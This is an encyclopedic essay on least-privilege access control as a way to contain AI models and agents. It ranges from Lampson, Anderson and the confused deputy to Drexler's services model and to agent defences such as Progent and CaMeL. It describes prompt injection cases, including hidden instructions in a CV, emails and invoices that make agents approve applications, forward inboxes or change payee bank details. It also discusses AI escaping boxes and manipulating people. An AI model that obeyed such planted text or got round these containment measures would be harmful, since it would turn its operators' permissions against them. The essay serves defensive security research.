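# Least-privilege access control as containment for AI models that can be copied or fine-tuned

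## Least privilege, access rights and trained models

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each program or user gets only the access its task needs. A program that prints invoices can read the invoices and use the printer but cannot open the payroll. If the program contains an error, or an intruder takes it over, it still cannot open the payroll. Engineers have used the rule for half a century and now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially to agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database.

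The aim is containment, which means keeping a system's effects within stated bounds even if the system, or someone using it, tries to exceed them. An invoice program's access rights determine most of the harm it can do. A trained AI model also has skills, such as writing software or explaining chemistry, that no list of access rights includes. People can copy the model, train it further, or train a second model on its answers. They can also combine several permitted services into something the operator meant to forbid. Whether least privilege still contains a model in these cases is a question for both security and machine learning, which use different vocabularies.

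### The access matrix

Security engineers call the active party (a user or a running program) a subject, and the thing it acts on (a file, a printer, another program) an object. A permission is an access right that a subject holds directly, such as the right to read one file. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) arranged permissions in a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object.

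The matrix below describes a company that rented out computer time in the late 1970s. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine.

| | Customer's own files | Compiler | Usage statistics | Billing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | read, write | run | none | none |
| **Compiler** | write, for the customer | – | write | write |

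The cell that gives the compiler write access to the billing records looks odd, because the compiler didn't need that access. It had to record statistics about its own use, so the operators let it write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records.

Under least privilege, operators grant an access right only where a task requires it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In one of their examples, an airline might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats for people whose names the agent can supply, but not print the whole passenger list, so that a police request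 for the list goes to the right level of management. The rule has barely changed since. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines least privilege as limiting access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks".

A matrix shows permissions at only one moment, so Lampson added rules for changing its cells. A subject with "owner" access to a file can grant others access to it, and a flag on each right shows whether its holder may pass it on. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one has to ask whether O'Hara can read it now, whether O'Hara can change its permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

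### The enforcement point

An access matrix has no effect unless hardware or software checks requests against it and allows or refuses them. The place where this happens is called the enforcement point. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets three requirements for it. The US Air Force commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The threat under consideration was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs freely.

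The enforcement point must check every request. Any program that bypasses it is also part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. The enforcement point must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can disable it. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise there is no way to know that it works. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for smallness because flaws that open unwanted paths do not show up in normal use, since normal users do not try improper paths. Finding these flaws requires reading the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it.

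Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system couldn't be relied on as the enforcement point either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had broken into it several times.

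Anderson was sceptical of such break-in tests as evidence of safety because, although they can reveal a flaw, the system's security remains unknown if the attack fails. Likewise, a week of failed attempts to trick an AI model does not show that the model is secure.

The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still includes all three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough to test completely. Anderson's scheme also assumed, among other things, that users were correctly identified and that the machine and its storage media were physically protected.

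### Authority can exceed permission

The company in the matrix above was Tymshare. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened there, which became a standard case in security. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive optional debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the request, because the compiler could write to anything in its home directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

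The customer had no permission to access those records. The compiler was a deputy, a program acting on someone else's behalf, and it had rights from both the customer who ran it and the operators who had installed it. The system gave it no way to specify which right it was using for which file. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler access to the directory.

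Limiting the compiler to the permissions it needed would have protected the billing records but left the vulnerability in place. The compiler needed to write to the statistics file, so a customer could have named that file instead. Hardy warns anyone looking for another solution to remember this.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, which is everything a subject can bring about, directly or through others that act on its requests. If Alice may read a file and may send messages to Bob, Bob can learn what is in the file whenever Alice passes on copies, though he has no permission to read it. The distinction explains what went wrong at Tymshare, where the customer had no permission over the billing records but had full authority to destroy them. Containment therefore depends on limiting authority. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether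 Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and consider the difference enormous.

Authority is also harder to work out than permissions, which an analyst can read off the matrix. To bound authority from the matrix alone, the analyst has to follow every path and assume that each program along it will do anything its permissions allow. For any given file, this gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". To turn a "maybe" into a "no", the analyst has to know how the programs in between behave, which for a compiler they can find out by reading its code.

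### Access lists and object capabilities

Most operating systems store the access matrix by column, giving each object a list of who may do what to it. Hardy proposed storing it by row instead, so that each subject holds its own object capabilities. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A subject can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it.

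At Tymshare, the customer gave the compiler a file name, which anyone can type, and the operating system looked up the rights separately. With object capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the customer would give it a reference to an output file. A customer without a reference to the billing records could not pass one to the compiler. Tymshare first tried a command that let a program switch between its two sets of rights, but some applications soon needed more than two.

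Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives a more familiar example. When a user opens a document in Microsoft Word, the operating system lets Word do anything the user may do, including deleting all their other files. If the "open file" window instead passed Word a reference to the chosen document alone, the user would notice no difference, but a faulty or malicious copy of Word could damage only that document.

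Access lists and object capabilities differ in how rights spread. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes this its main objection to the view, often found in textbooks, that the two are equivalent because access lists store the columns of the access matrix and capabilities store the rows. Access lists usually name user accounts, so all of a person's programs share that person's rights. Object capabilities belong to individual running programs and move only along existing connections. For example, Alice can give Bob a reference to Carol only if Alice already holds references to both. A group of programs with no path to the outside therefore cannot acquire one by cooperating, however badly they behave, which is about as close to a proof of containment as access control gets.

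The holder of a reference can still misuse the resource it names, though. The solution to the confused deputy problem also assumes that the program uses each reference for its proper purpose, as an ordinary compiler does. Language models, which read and produce text, cannot be relied on to do this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply.

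David C doubts that anyone will ever fully cure this, and recommends limiting what the model can do with ordinary software outside it, whatever text the model has read. One simple version lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, so an agent reading email from strangers would get no tool that a stranger should not have. The access matrix alone then limits the model's authority, which seems right for a deputy whose behaviour nobody can establish by reading it.

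### What a trained model is

A trained model consists of a file of weights and the code to run them. The weights are numbers that training adjusts, over many examples, until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an ordinary external drive. The company also published some of its software for running models efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

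The code does much the same arithmetic whatever the user asks. The model's abilities depend mostly on the values of its weights, and no part of the file is labelled as chemistry or French. This matters if the model is meant to serve as its own enforcement point, trained to decline certain requests. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Instructions and weights are only loosely comparable, but 2.8 trillion weights are unlikely to be easier to verify.

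Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training. It changes the model's weights and produces a new weights file. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own support conversations so that it answers in the company's style.

What someone can do with a model depends on whether they have its weights. Users reach a hosted model only through its owner's servers. The owner can update, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. A weight holder is anyone who has a model's weights and can run or alter them, which includes the developer of a hosted model and would include a thief who copied the file.

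In Anderson's terms, the owner's servers are a natural enforcement point for a hosted model, because every request has to pass through them. An open-weight model has no such point. The developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the filter runs on the weight holder's machine, without the physical protection that Anderson assumed, so the weight holder can leave it out.

### Services and abilities

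The difference that matters most for containment is between services and abilities. A service is something outside the model that it can call on, such as a search tool, a database or another model. An ability is something the model itself can do because of its training. (Machine-learning researchers usually say "capability", a word that security had already taken.)

An agent that relies on an online translator for Portuguese, for example, must send out each text as a request, which an enforcement point can refuse. If the model learned Portuguese in training, it can translate without sending a request, so the enforcement point has nothing to refuse. The operator can still block the finished translation before it reaches the user, or try to change the model. If someone copies the weights to another computer, the copy can still translate Portuguese, even though it doesn't include the password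 to the online translator.

In their account of access control, Miller and Shapiro describe plain data, such as a number, as limited by knowledge and not by permission. A program that can work out the right number has it, whether the number is 3 or somebody's private key. Access control governs which other parties a program can affect or hear from. It has never governed what a program can compute from what it already holds, and that includes a model's abilities.

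The border between a model's abilities and the services it uses can shift. A model without a calculator may do the sum itself, so withholding a service limits the outcome only if the model has no ability that can replace it. An agent can also use a second, stronger model's ability as a service by sending that model questions. The operator can then end the agent's use of that ability at once by cutting the connection.

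Saltzer and Schroeder also advised starting from no access and adding permissions one by one. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate access, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been blocked and may go unnoticed. Developers of large models work in the less safe order. They train on broad data, which produces many abilities at once, including some that nobody wanted, and then try to remove a few.

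### Where a restriction can sit

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, it does less harm. Developers can apply access restrictions in four places.

Ordinary software around an agent can control which tools, files and accounts the model can use. This is least privilege in its original form, and it works by withholding services from the model.

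When a model is hosted, the owner's servers can check who is making a request and for what purpose, and can withhold an answer or send the user to a weaker model. The owner can therefore limit an ability to certain users, even though the weights still encode it.

A restriction can also act inside the model's computation. The code that runs the model switches off part of it for a single request, which removes an ability for that request only. Like the checks around an agent and at the interface, this restriction depends on code that anyone who holds the weights can replace.

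Finally, a developer can change the weights, either by leaving material out of the training data or by further training meant to remove an ability. Copies of the weights keep this restriction. How well it lasts depends on whether the ability is absent or only suppressed. The weights do not encode an absent ability, so someone would have to teach it anew, but they still encode a suppressed one even though it does not normally show.

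## The argument that withholding services contains an AI system

If nobody can verify a model's trillions of weights, an operator could instead treat the model as a sealed box and control only what goes in, what comes out and which services it can call on. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a detailed case that this can work. He wrote the 210-page report at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

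Many writers on AI risk at the time expected advanced AI to arrive as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler expected a large collection of systems, which he called services, that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and then stop. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, because one of the services would develop new ones. Any one system can call on the others if somebody has connected them.

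The argument for containment is spread over several chapters. Put in order, it has five steps, and Drexler leaves the last one unstated:

1. A system cannot do a task that needs information or resources it lacks.
2. The limit carries over to groups of systems, because no component can pass on what it does not have.
3. A system that can use an outside service during training will not develop the same ability itself.
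4. Optimizing a system for a task removes abilities that the task does not need.
5. The system stays behind the boundary where these limits apply.

None of the steps requires anyone to understand how the system works internally, and Drexler thought it unwise to assume that anyone would. He also thought that such limits hold at any level of intelligence, which would allow an operator to contain a system much cleverer than the operator.

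### Information the system never had

Drexler points out that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. His earlier paper, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), looks more closely at what a very intelligent system could guess. Vocabulary is an accident of history, so a system that had never met a human language could not work out the words of English, or even that the dictionary should be in English rather than Chinese or Klingon. Much of biology is similar, and chemistry depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Mathematics and logic are different, because any system with a general ability to learn probably contains some of them already and can derive more.

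So the limit is firm for arbitrary facts, such as a randomly chosen password, but much weaker for anything a system can derive. How much weaker depends on how well the system reasons, which the operator had hoped not to need to know. Drexler concedes that for informal knowledge of the world, the extent of what a system could infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". Tasks also leak information, as when a request to design a heat shield reveals that somebody is building a spacecraft.

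For a language model, the timing of the withholding also matters. Drexler's claim covers information that is missing both in training and in use, but an agent's operator usually controls only its use, after the model has learned from an enormous amount of public text. Withholding the company payroll at that stage is still effective because it was never in the training data, but withholding a chemistry textbook achieves little.

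The second step extends the limit to groups of components. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have", Drexler writes, no matter how the components encode their messages. An operator therefore does not have to read those messages, which is useful if the components have developed a private code.

The 2015 paper sketches how an engineering system might do this. One component discusses the job with the customer in words and drawings. Another turns the result into a formal physical specification. Others generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalogue. The component that talks to the customer does no engineering, and the components that do never receive ordinary language.

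Strictly, the limit applies to the group as a whole. If two components start with information *A* and *B*, and nothing else comes in, whatever either later knows must follow from *A* and *B* together, but not necessarily from either alone. For example, two components that each hold half of a password can recover the whole. Drexler accepts that abilities can also be combined. His techniques "cannot ensure safety" in themselves, because someone could combine specialists into a system with effectively unlimited abilities. Researchers have since tested this risk with language models.

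### The parallel with object capabilities

Work on object capabilities led to a similar proposal. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (Duettmann, 2023) describes Duettmann's joint work with Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, who helped to separate permission from authority. Their work treats AI safety as a problem of secure cooperation between people and AI systems. Drexler credits conversations with Miller for shaping his ideas, so the two lines of thought are connected.

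In their everyday example, a customer wants a courier to collect a parcel. With a key to the house, the courier could take the parcel or anything else inside. If the customer hands over only the parcel, the worst the courier can do is lose or damage it. The courier can pass the parcel on to a driver, but cannot pass on access to the house. Programs built on this pattern cannot read or alter each other's contents. They interact through requests, each of which carries just enough access for the job.

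Duettmann connects this to a later version of Drexler's model, in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the chosen one. Someone has to open each channel between these systems, and each channel brings some risk.

Nobody can pass on a file reference or a piece of information that they lack. However, Alice may well deduce Carol's salary, while no amount of reasoning will give her an unforgeable reference to Carol. The limit on what a group can obtain is therefore strict for access but weak for information. It is weaker still for abilities, which a system can acquire through practice or by learning from another system's answers.

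The parcel analogy also assumes that everyone knows where the boundaries are. Request formats and rules of consent mark the boundaries between people and today's programs. Duettmann does not claim to know what would mark them for much more advanced AI, and expects people and AI systems to keep renegotiating them.

### Drexler's controls

Drexler lists six ways in which developers could apply limits from outside, without knowing how a system represents anything internally.

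| Control | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Bound the range of information | Developers select what the system receives |
| Distillation | Bound the amount of information | Developers make the system as compact as its task allows |
| Checkpoint and restart | Control what the system retains | Each task starts from the same saved state |
| Focused curricula | Produce specialists | Each system trains on one subject |
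| Composition of specialists | Handle complex tasks | Several narrow systems divide the work |
| Optimization as a constraint | Leave no spare capacity | Training penalizes wasted resources and side effects |

Drexler used "distillation" to mean a kind of compression, rather than its usual meaning of training one model on another's answers. In the 2015 paper, he imagines a difficult situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems and nobody understands how they work. Developers would use such a system to rewrite an AI as compactly as possible while keeping its ability to learn. The rewriting would remove anything bulky and easy to teach later, including vocabulary. Like an infant, the resulting AI could learn any language but would know none. Developers would then teach different subjects to different copies, and could compress each copy again until it kept only what its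 specialty required and could no longer learn.

This plan relies on the system not resisting. Drexler assumes that developers can apply the controls before resistance becomes a danger, if necessary by going back to an earlier, harmless version. He considers that a system might hide plans inside structures it needs for its work, and answers that a very capable compression process would presumably replace those structures with fresh ones. His answer depends heavily on that assumption, and the compressor is itself an AI that nobody understands. In security engineering, containment has to hold even when the system tries to get around it. Knowledge metering meets that standard for arbitrary facts, such as a random password, because trying harder does not help a system guess them. It is much less clear that compression meets it.

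Checkpoint and restart has turned out to be easy in one respect, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, and an operator can start every task from the same weights. But Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while they work, and that a system with access to an external memory could do so without further training. For example, an agent that keeps notes in a file can carry information past a restart unless the operator also resets the file or uses ordinary access control to restrict who can write to it.

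### Abilities left outside

Suppose a model has a good calculator available throughout its training. Learning to do sums internally would use up capacity and gain nothing, so training should favour calling the calculator. Drexler concludes that under "appropriate optimization pressures" the model will not develop an equivalent ability of its own. It must then call an identifiable service whenever it needs to do a sum.

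This would be very useful for containment because it would turn abilities that an enforcement point cannot refuse into services that it can. An operator could also monitor the calls. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production would have good reason to consult services on preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service on nerve poisons should be investigated.

The conditions are demanding, though. The service has to be available during training and use fewer resources than an internal substitute, and the developer has to penalize waste strongly enough for the difference to matter. Drexler cites no experiment at this point in the argument. Developers of language models also tend to train a model on text first and connect it to tools later, so the model has already learned some arithmetic and some Portuguese before it gets a calculator or an online translator.

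A developer could still try to keep one particular ability outside the model from the beginning. The developer would have to supply the service and also keep material that teaches the ability out of the training data, because a model that learns from ordinary text will pick up many skills that the service was supposed to replace.

### Abilities that no task needs

Drexler argues that strong optimization narrows a system, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. On this view, an efficient translator will never plan a vehicle's route, because route planning uses computing resources without improving the translation. The harder developers optimize, the less capacity the components have for anything else, until none is left for planning world domination.

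He attaches conditions to this as well. The task must have limits in space, time and scope, and the measure of success must penalize resource use and unwanted effects. Developers could set the price of computing above the market price during training to remove more of what the task does not need.

About a month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. Such models learn by predicting the next piece of text, on any subject. Knowledge of chemistry helps to predict a chemistry textbook, for example. Almost every ability helps with some text, so optimizing harder for prediction produces more abilities. A shop that only needs a chatbot to handle returns gets one that can also discuss organic chemistry.

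This means that Drexler's reasoning, which was about bounded tasks, does not cover how developers now build the most widely used systems, although it does not strictly refute that reasoning.

Drexler came close to the problem in his chapter on translation. A really good translator has to know about sport, history and people's motives, so tightly limiting its knowledge would make it translate worse. He also expected developers, for the sake of efficiency, to draw loose boundaries between specialists, since a module for translating chemistry textbooks does better if it can use one trained on mathematics. He still regarded translation as safe, partly because a translator only turns one text into another. But a general chatbot does that too, so the translator is narrow because of what its developers trained it to do, not because of its form of output.

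Barnett (2023) illustrates the economic side of this with an invented example in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for his model. Suppose building a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Ten separate systems would cost $10 trillion, while the general model with ten adaptations would cost just over $1 trillion. Drexler treats unneeded abilities as an expense that developers will cut, but in Barnett's example developers pay for the general abilities once and use them for every task.

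Barnett does see a reason for some specialization to return. General models cost more to run, so companies will want to adapt and then shrink them, at least for jobs like translation. A model that does the work of a chief executive might have to stay general. But a shrunken model starts with the general model's abilities and keeps any that adapting and shrinking it don't remove. Problems in the general model may also carry over to every model made from it.

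Shah already expected in 2019 that a general agent, once somebody could build one, would outperform Drexler's specialised services at most tasks. Deep learning seemed to show that one system trained on a whole problem works better than a structure assembled from parts. Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. So far the evidence from language models supports Shah's view, at least for work that consists of reading and writing. A commenter on Barnett's post went further and saw AI moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

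Drexler revisited the report in 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide many different services. He accepted that this significantly weakened one of his arguments against general agents, that they would be more complicated to build, but he did not think it settled the matter. Such agents now looked easier to achieve than he had supposed. He thought his account of control at the boundaries still fitted what companies were doing, because they used fine-tuning and instructions to give general models narrow jobs. He described the resulting focus as flawed but bounded. In a 2025 essay for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he still treated specialization as central, and described even the generalist's job as becoming "a specialized role".

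This seems right as a description of how companies use AI, but it gives up most of what the fourth step was supposed to provide. A role describes what a model is meant to do, and a general model in a narrow role may still have all the abilities it had before. Containment has to account for what the model could do with those abilities if things don't go as intended.

### Staying behind the boundary

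Every limit described so far applies to a system running in a particular place with particular connections. Drexler does not list this condition among his assumptions, and two of his chapters give reasons to doubt that it will hold. In one, he argues that competitive AI will not stay in a box. He expects many organizations to develop AI, so that the total capacity outside any box exceeds the capacity inside it, and he expects people to be able to train and run any given design as often as they like. In the other, he compares machine learning with school. Every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, but a machine can acquire what another machine has learned through a software download. This is an advantage, as Drexler says, but it also means that a copy of the weights can run where none of the original operator's limits apply.

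His remedy is to have many AI systems of similar ability compete with a dangerous one and keep it in check. That might work, but it is no longer least privilege, because safety would depend on the strength of the other systems rather than on what the dangerous one lacks.

Drexler acknowledges that the services he proposes could help malicious people and make it easier to build the kind of general agent he hoped to make unnecessary. A group of services might also start to behave like such an agent without anyone having planned it. He sees "no bright line" between the safe services and the unsafe agents, and says he is not claiming that any of the controls he lists is necessary or sufficient.

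In the comments on Shah's summary on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, Wei Dai asked why somebody wouldn't build a general agent from the available services as soon as they could. Dai also worried that it would be hard to restrict access to the more basic services, and that the services that make the whole arrangement safer might arrive late or not at all. Shah agreed that this seemed right.

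### Effects through people and machines

An AI system can cause effects far outside its permissions even if it stays where it is and lacks everything its operator meant to withhold. *PoMP and Circumstance*, a LessWrong post about the "Principle of Minimal Privilege", starts from the naive proposal that an AI should have no control over anything physical. The post raises three problems with this proposal: control of something digital often leads to control of something physical, an AI can pretend to be a human or to be passing on a human's message, and many people are willing to follow an AI's instructions.

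The post gives no figures for any of these, but they can matter even if they are rare. In each case, authority exceeds permission, as it did at Tymshare. An agent may have no access to a building's doors but be able to edit the calendar that sets their opening hours. An agent that cannot make payments may be able to write to somebody who can. The agent's row of the access matrix would include neither the doors nor the payments.

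An analyst can trace the connection to the doors and read the door system's code, but can't inspect a person that way. If the agent can send messages to an employee, a cautious analyst has to assume that it may be able to get the employee to do anything they are allowed to do. Limiting the employee's permissions then becomes part of containing the agent.

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem that involves no pretence. Suppose somebody asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service has a limited task, produces a plan and stops, as Drexler recommends. Those limits don't guarantee that the plan is harmless, and people might carry it out. Shah replied that the danger would then lie in the plan, where it felt easier to deal with, but admitted being unable to say why. One plausible reason is that people can inspect a plan before they act on it. This helps only if they understand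 the plan and nobody has removed the inspection to save time.

Drexler's partial answer is that developers can optimize an advisory system to predict what would happen if people took a piece of advice, without optimizing it to get the advice accepted. The system would then have no built-in reason to manipulate anyone. But he warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

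Narrow outputs also offer some protection. In the 2015 paper, Drexler suggests letting specialist systems return results only in fixed formats, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications, which are hard to use to persuade people. The restriction would barely hinder a circuit designer, but it would make a conversational assistant useless.

Even a program with few permissions can sometimes act through its user. *PoMP and Circumstance* describes untrusted code that runs in a sealed compartment and can only draw a web page. If the compartment holds private data, the code can draw a link that sends the data to an outsider when the user clicks it. The post's solution is to replace the general drawing functions with custom ones that refuse links to arbitrary addresses. The programmer who writes them must first notice that the code can send data through the user's clicks.

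## Limiting the tools and data an agent can reach

An agent is a loop between a model and ordinary software. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to read an email or pay a bill. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model produces only text, so apart from what its answers lead people to do, all its effects pass through software that can refuse a request. This makes an agent's tools the most natural place to apply least privilege to AI.

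The main reason to limit an agent's tools and data is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. A model that follows them becomes a confused deputy, using its operator's permissions on the attacker's behalf. *Conflux* (2026) argues that software outside the model cannot prevent this in general unless it also keeps the agent from reading anything untrusted. A more realistic aim is to stop a hijacked agent from taking actions the attacker had no right to request.

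### From a task to a set of permissions

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives a detailed design for this. It starts with a template for each kind of task, written once by someone who knows the work. A bookkeeping agent's template, for instance, might allow it to read three tables and post to one chat channel. When a task begins, software compares the template with the permissions of the person who started the task and those of the agent service, and keeps only what all three allow. It then applies any further rules from the owners of the data. The result is the most access the agent can have during that run, and the agent cannot negotiate for more.

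Every tool call then goes to an enforcement point outside the model. It checks the whole request, including details such as the recipient, and executes exactly the request it checked, so nothing can change in between. It refuses anything the policy does not list. A second enforcement point on the network blocks connections to unlisted addresses, in case the agent finds a way around the first. Instructions in the prompt, such as "never send data to third parties", may influence the model but do not count as enforcement, because someone can talk their way past them (Silverlock).

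The agent's credentials, the digital keys that open a database or a bank account, expire by the time the task ends. They also work only with a second key that the model never receives, so an outsider cannot use a stolen credential by itself.

Permissions can shrink during the task but never grow. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent fetches a report from a payment processor and compares it with the company's ledgers. Before the model sees the report, the software removes the agent's access to the processor's support desk. If a ledger entry contains a hidden instruction to send the account history to support, the agent's call fails. Silverlock gives no test results and acknowledges that data could still leak through a destination the policy allows.

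### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email, the firm keeps records of what it has ordered and received, and the bank holds a list of payees. The quickest way to get the agent working is to give it the finance manager's logins. The table compares what a hijacked agent could do with those logins and what it could do with only the access it needs for the job.

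| | Broad grant | Smallest sufficient grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Mailbox** | Read all email and write to customers in the firm's name | See four fields from each invoice |
| **Company records** | Read, alter or delete anything | Read orders and delivery receipts |
| **Bank** | Pay any amount to anyone and add new payees | Pay a listed supplier the amount of an open order |
| **Network** | Send everything it has read to an outsider | Connect only to the bank and the records |
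| **Login** | Leak a password that works for months | Leak a credential that expires with the task |

Even with the smaller grant, a hijacked agent could pay a supplier for goods that arrived damaged, or make no payments. A permission limits which calls an agent may make, but the agent can still make permitted calls at the wrong time or for the wrong reason.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents for a firm, with separate agents to approve and make payments. One test used an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note asking for a change to the supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the agent that could edit the payee list, and in 7 of those 23, that agent made the change. The firm lost no money in these runs because the agents had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment to the supplier would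 have gone to the new one.

Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a small conventional program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The remaining agents kept all their tools, so the restriction that worked was the one on data. It works because paying an invoice takes only a few fixed fields. It would not suit an agent that summarizes customers' complaints, which has to read what the customers wrote.

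### Progent

An accounts office can write a template for each job because the jobs repeat. A personal assistant gets a different request every time, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each request.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule applies to one tool and sets conditions on the details of a call, such as the recipient or the amount. The software checks each call without using a model. It checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent then gets an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

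In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be sent over Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy must expand to allow reading emails and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and the agent still posts the summary.

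Alice's list and the outsider's instruction both arrive by email, and both call for new permissions. Progent deals with this by treating additions and removals differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. An update from P to P′ takes effect automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical formulas, checks whether this holds. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if a hidden instruction has fooled the model that writes the policies.

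Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks with attackers' instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The formal guarantee holds only between approvals, so it did not protect against a bad expansion. The low rates depended largely on the policy-writing model, which seldom proposed the permissions that attackers wanted. A policy based on the user's request alone, with no later updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

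Progent does not cover attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. For example, a shopping agent must be able to buy products, and planted text may persuade it to choose the attacker's product.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system meant to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's plan. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, which separate software runs step by step. If a step needs information from an untrusted text, such as the total on an invoice, a second model with no tools extracts it. An instruction hidden in the invoice might make the second model return the wrong total, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

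*SPA* (2026) explains that, as the program runs, CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy for each tool. CaMeL's developers call the records capabilities, but unlike object capabilities, they are labels on data. Alhindi gives the example of a policy that refuses a payment if the recipient came from an email. Under that policy, the invoice agent could take the amount from the invoice but would need a more trustworthy source for the account number, such as the bank's payee list.

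In their summary of CaMeL's results, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026, *NOMOS*) report that with some models, no attack succeeded. In the best-known configuration, the agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

If a model writes the plan before anything has read Alice's email, the plan cannot include the steps on her list, so some loss of functionality is built into the design. Progent can add those steps later, but someone then has to approve an expansion of permissions that might come from an attacker.

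Data tracking also becomes more restrictive as data is combined. A summary of ten emails inherits the restrictions on all ten, so the software may block harmless uses of it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyses this problem for different arrangements of agents, without running any language model. Confining sensitive tools to particular agents reduces the unnecessary blocking but cannot eliminate it, so an operator still needs a way to declare certain data safe to release.

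### Later designs

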